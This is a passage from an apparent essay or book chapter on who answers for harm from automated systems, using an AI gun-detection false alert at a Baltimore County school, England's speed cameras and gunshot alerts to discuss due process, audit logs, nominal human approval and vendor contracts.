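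Elish's idea fits her only partly, because she had more control than the Air France pilots had over their autopilot. Nothing in the software made her report the alert. If she tried to contact safety staff first, as she told investigators, her decision is easier to understand, but she still has to answer for it.

According to UA.News, her message to the school officer said that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is correct, she expressed a doubt that was missing from the report the first officer received. Whoever left it out may have contributed as much to what went wrong as she did, but has received far less attention.

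Some of the anger at her is about a text she sent afterwards. According to the complaint, the school officer texted her that it had been a bag of chips, with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". Her reply was callous towards four students whom police had just held at gunpoint. But she sent it after the police had finished, so it does not help explain why they came.

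People can also blame the software. One officer reportedly told the students that "AI is not the best". An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause, although people had corrected its error 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Blaming the software shifts responsibility from everyone else involved to the vendor. Jones, a former fire chief, was closer to the truth when he told The Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points".

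### Contesting a photograph and contesting an alert

The law professor Danielle Keats Citron was more concerned with the person affected by an automated decision. Due process, an American constitutional requirement, obliges the government to give people fair notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation can defeat both protections. A program may leave no usable record of the rule it applied, and the official hearing an appeal may trust the computer too much.

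She proposed that agencies keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, test their software, and open its source code to outside scrutiny. She also proposed that officials hearing appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on the computer.

These safeguards cost money, and American courts weigh the cost of extra procedures against their likely benefit. Citron pointed out that an error in a program affects many people at once. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine the program behind a $100 fine. No driver would pay that, and no court would order it for one fine. If the same fault had affected 2,650 drivers, the number of wrong activations in England, the examination would cost less than $8 per driver.

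Her proposals suit the driver much better than the person stopped in the street:

| | Driver fined by a camera | Person stopped after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | The time, place and alleged speed | Perhaps only that police had a report |
| What they dispute | Whether they broke a published limit | Whether officers had enough reason to act, and acted reasonably |
| When they can object | Usually before paying | After the stop |
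| Who decides | An appeals officer or a court | A complaints office, or a court if they can bring a case |
| What winning achieves | No fine | Possibly money, but the stop has already happened |

The Kenwood students say they learned about the false alert only afterwards. They had advantages that most people would lack, including body-camera footage, national news coverage, a state investigation and free legal help. A man stopped near the site of a gunshot alert may never learn that there was one.

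If the police find an illegal gun on a man they stop and prosecutors charge him, his lawyer can demand the records behind the stop. If the police find nothing and let him go, there is no prosecution in which to demand them, so an innocent person can have more trouble than a guilty one learning about the automated system.

Police could fix some of this by giving a slip to everyone they stop because of an alert, with the alert's number, the type of sensor and an address for complaints. They cannot give notice before an emergency, but they can give it within minutes. Without the slip, the person stopped would not know to ask for Citron's audit trail, so it would be of little use to them.

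### Which records to ask for

Lawyers who challenge machine evidence often ask for the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. The code is useful when the dispute is about a written rule. An expert who read the code for England's cameras might have found the grace period, but the code alone would not have shown how often the motorway signs changed too quickly for it.

Source code is less helpful for a gun detector based on a neural network. The detector's behaviour depends largely on numbers the network learned from examples, and a lawyer cannot work out from them why it mistook a packet for a pistol. It would be better for an expert to run the exact version used that day on hundreds of similar pictures, some with guns and some without. The vendor would have to keep each old version to allow this.

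Gunshot alerts raise another problem, because people can change the software's classification. The software may label a bang as a firework, and the company's reviewer may decide it was gunfire. Overruling the software is part of the reviewer's job, so a change is not suspicious in itself. But a defendant needs to know about it if prosecutors use the alert to show that someone fired a gun.

The defence needs the original recording, the software's first output and a list of every later edit to the label or location, with the time, person and reason for each. Neither the final alert nor the source code would reveal those edits. It matters greatly whether a reviewer made an edit within a minute of the bang or three weeks later at a detective's request.

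Vendors reasonably worry about competitors seeing their code. A court can protect them by letting an independent expert examine the code under a confidentiality order. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the history of a single alert, because a competitor would learn very little from it. Prosecutors should not rely on a company's evidence if the company will not let the defence test it.

### What a signature proves

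Hartzog and colleagues describe a possible red-light system that runs automatically from detection to citation, with "only a cursory inspection" by an official. If that official approves 1,200 citations in an hour, she has three seconds for each. That might be enough to reject an unreadable plate, but not to check whether the driver had a green arrow. If she approves the whole list with one click, she has examined none of them. The citations would still carry the same kind of approval as those reviewed by Steve Silva in Modesto, who rejected about one in five.

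A signature on a citation shows who was supposed to check it, but not whether that person looked at it, had enough information or could have refused to sign. An official who certifies a check she did not make has done something wrong, even if every citation is correct. Still, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who gave her 1,200 citations an hour to check. Whether deliberately or just to save money, they have put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

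Approval can also make a weak alert look stronger. Omnilert said its staff had "verified and forwarded" the Kenwood picture within seconds. Someone who reads "verified" may think a reviewer confirmed there was a gun, when the reviewer only agreed that a small shape looked like one.

An auditor could detect nominal approval fairly easily. Strong signs would be hundreds of approvals in the same second, a reviewer who never rejects anything, or approvals under the name of someone who, according to the staff rota, was not at work.

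### What each remedy would have revealed

The remedies that people usually propose would have exposed different faults in the cases so far:

| Remedy | Kenwood | England's motorway cameras | Chicago's gunshot alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of alerts, changes and cancellations | Who had opened the cancellation before police set off | Which activations used an old limit, if the log included the signs | Which alerts a reviewer had relabelled |
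| Published error rates | How rarely an alert needed the police | Almost nothing, because errors were so rare | How few dispatches produced evidence of a gun offence |
| Independent audit | Missing training records and alerts escaping the system | The mismatch, if auditors compared cameras with signs | Missed or mislabelled shots, if auditors staged some |
| Contract terms | Little directly, but they could guarantee access to records | The same | The same, including the city's right to its data |
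| Named decision-maker | Whether anyone could stop a dispatch after a cancellation | Who could suspend the fines | Who could lower an alert's priority |

Logs are the most useful of these, because auditors and courts depend on them. Omnilert's log would have been incomplete, since the alert left the system as a screenshot. An investigator would have to combine it with text messages, radio recordings and the dispatcher's notes to find where the principal's doubt stopped being passed on. The organisations should agree in advance to keep these records and synchronise their clocks.

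Published error rates need careful definitions. WSVN reports that more than 99 per cent of Baltimore County's alerts were false positives that needed no police response, but the inspector general counted alerts that required a call to the police, not alerts that correctly showed a gun. A district should publish how many alerts it received, how many showed a real gun and how many led it to call the police.

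The neighbouring Baltimore City school system uses scanners made by another company, Evolv, at the entrances of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that students make 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30 per cent set off an alert. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year.

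Officials suggested that the scanners were a deterrent. The same figures could also mean that the scanners missed weapons, or that students rarely brought any. A councilman pointed to a federal settlement over allegations that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in schools. Alert counts don't measure how many weapons the scanners miss, but an independent auditor could test this by carrying harmless test weapons through the entrances and counting how many the scanners detect.

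A contract is a good place to require such tests, because the buyer has the most influence before signing. Baltimore County agreed to pay Omnilert $2.66 million under a contract that runs until May 2027, and no other company bid, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). A sole bidder can resist terms it dislikes, but a school board considering a renewal can still insist that the vendor keep old software versions, give investigators its logs and show a cancellation on every live copy of an alert. The contract should also state who pays when an alert causes harm.

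Naming a decision-maker at Kenwood would have helped only if that person had controlled police dispatch. The safety office already had authority to validate or cancel alerts, but the principal and the school officer could start a police response without that office. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a trade blog post, says the inspector general identified a failure in how the school delegated authority.

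Sending every call about a gun through one office would be dangerous, because a principal who sees a gunman or hears shots must be able to call the police at once. The restriction should apply only when the software's alert is the sole evidence. The safety office would then have to confirm the alert before a dispatcher sent armed officers, and the office's director would have to answer for the delay if the gun turned out to be real.
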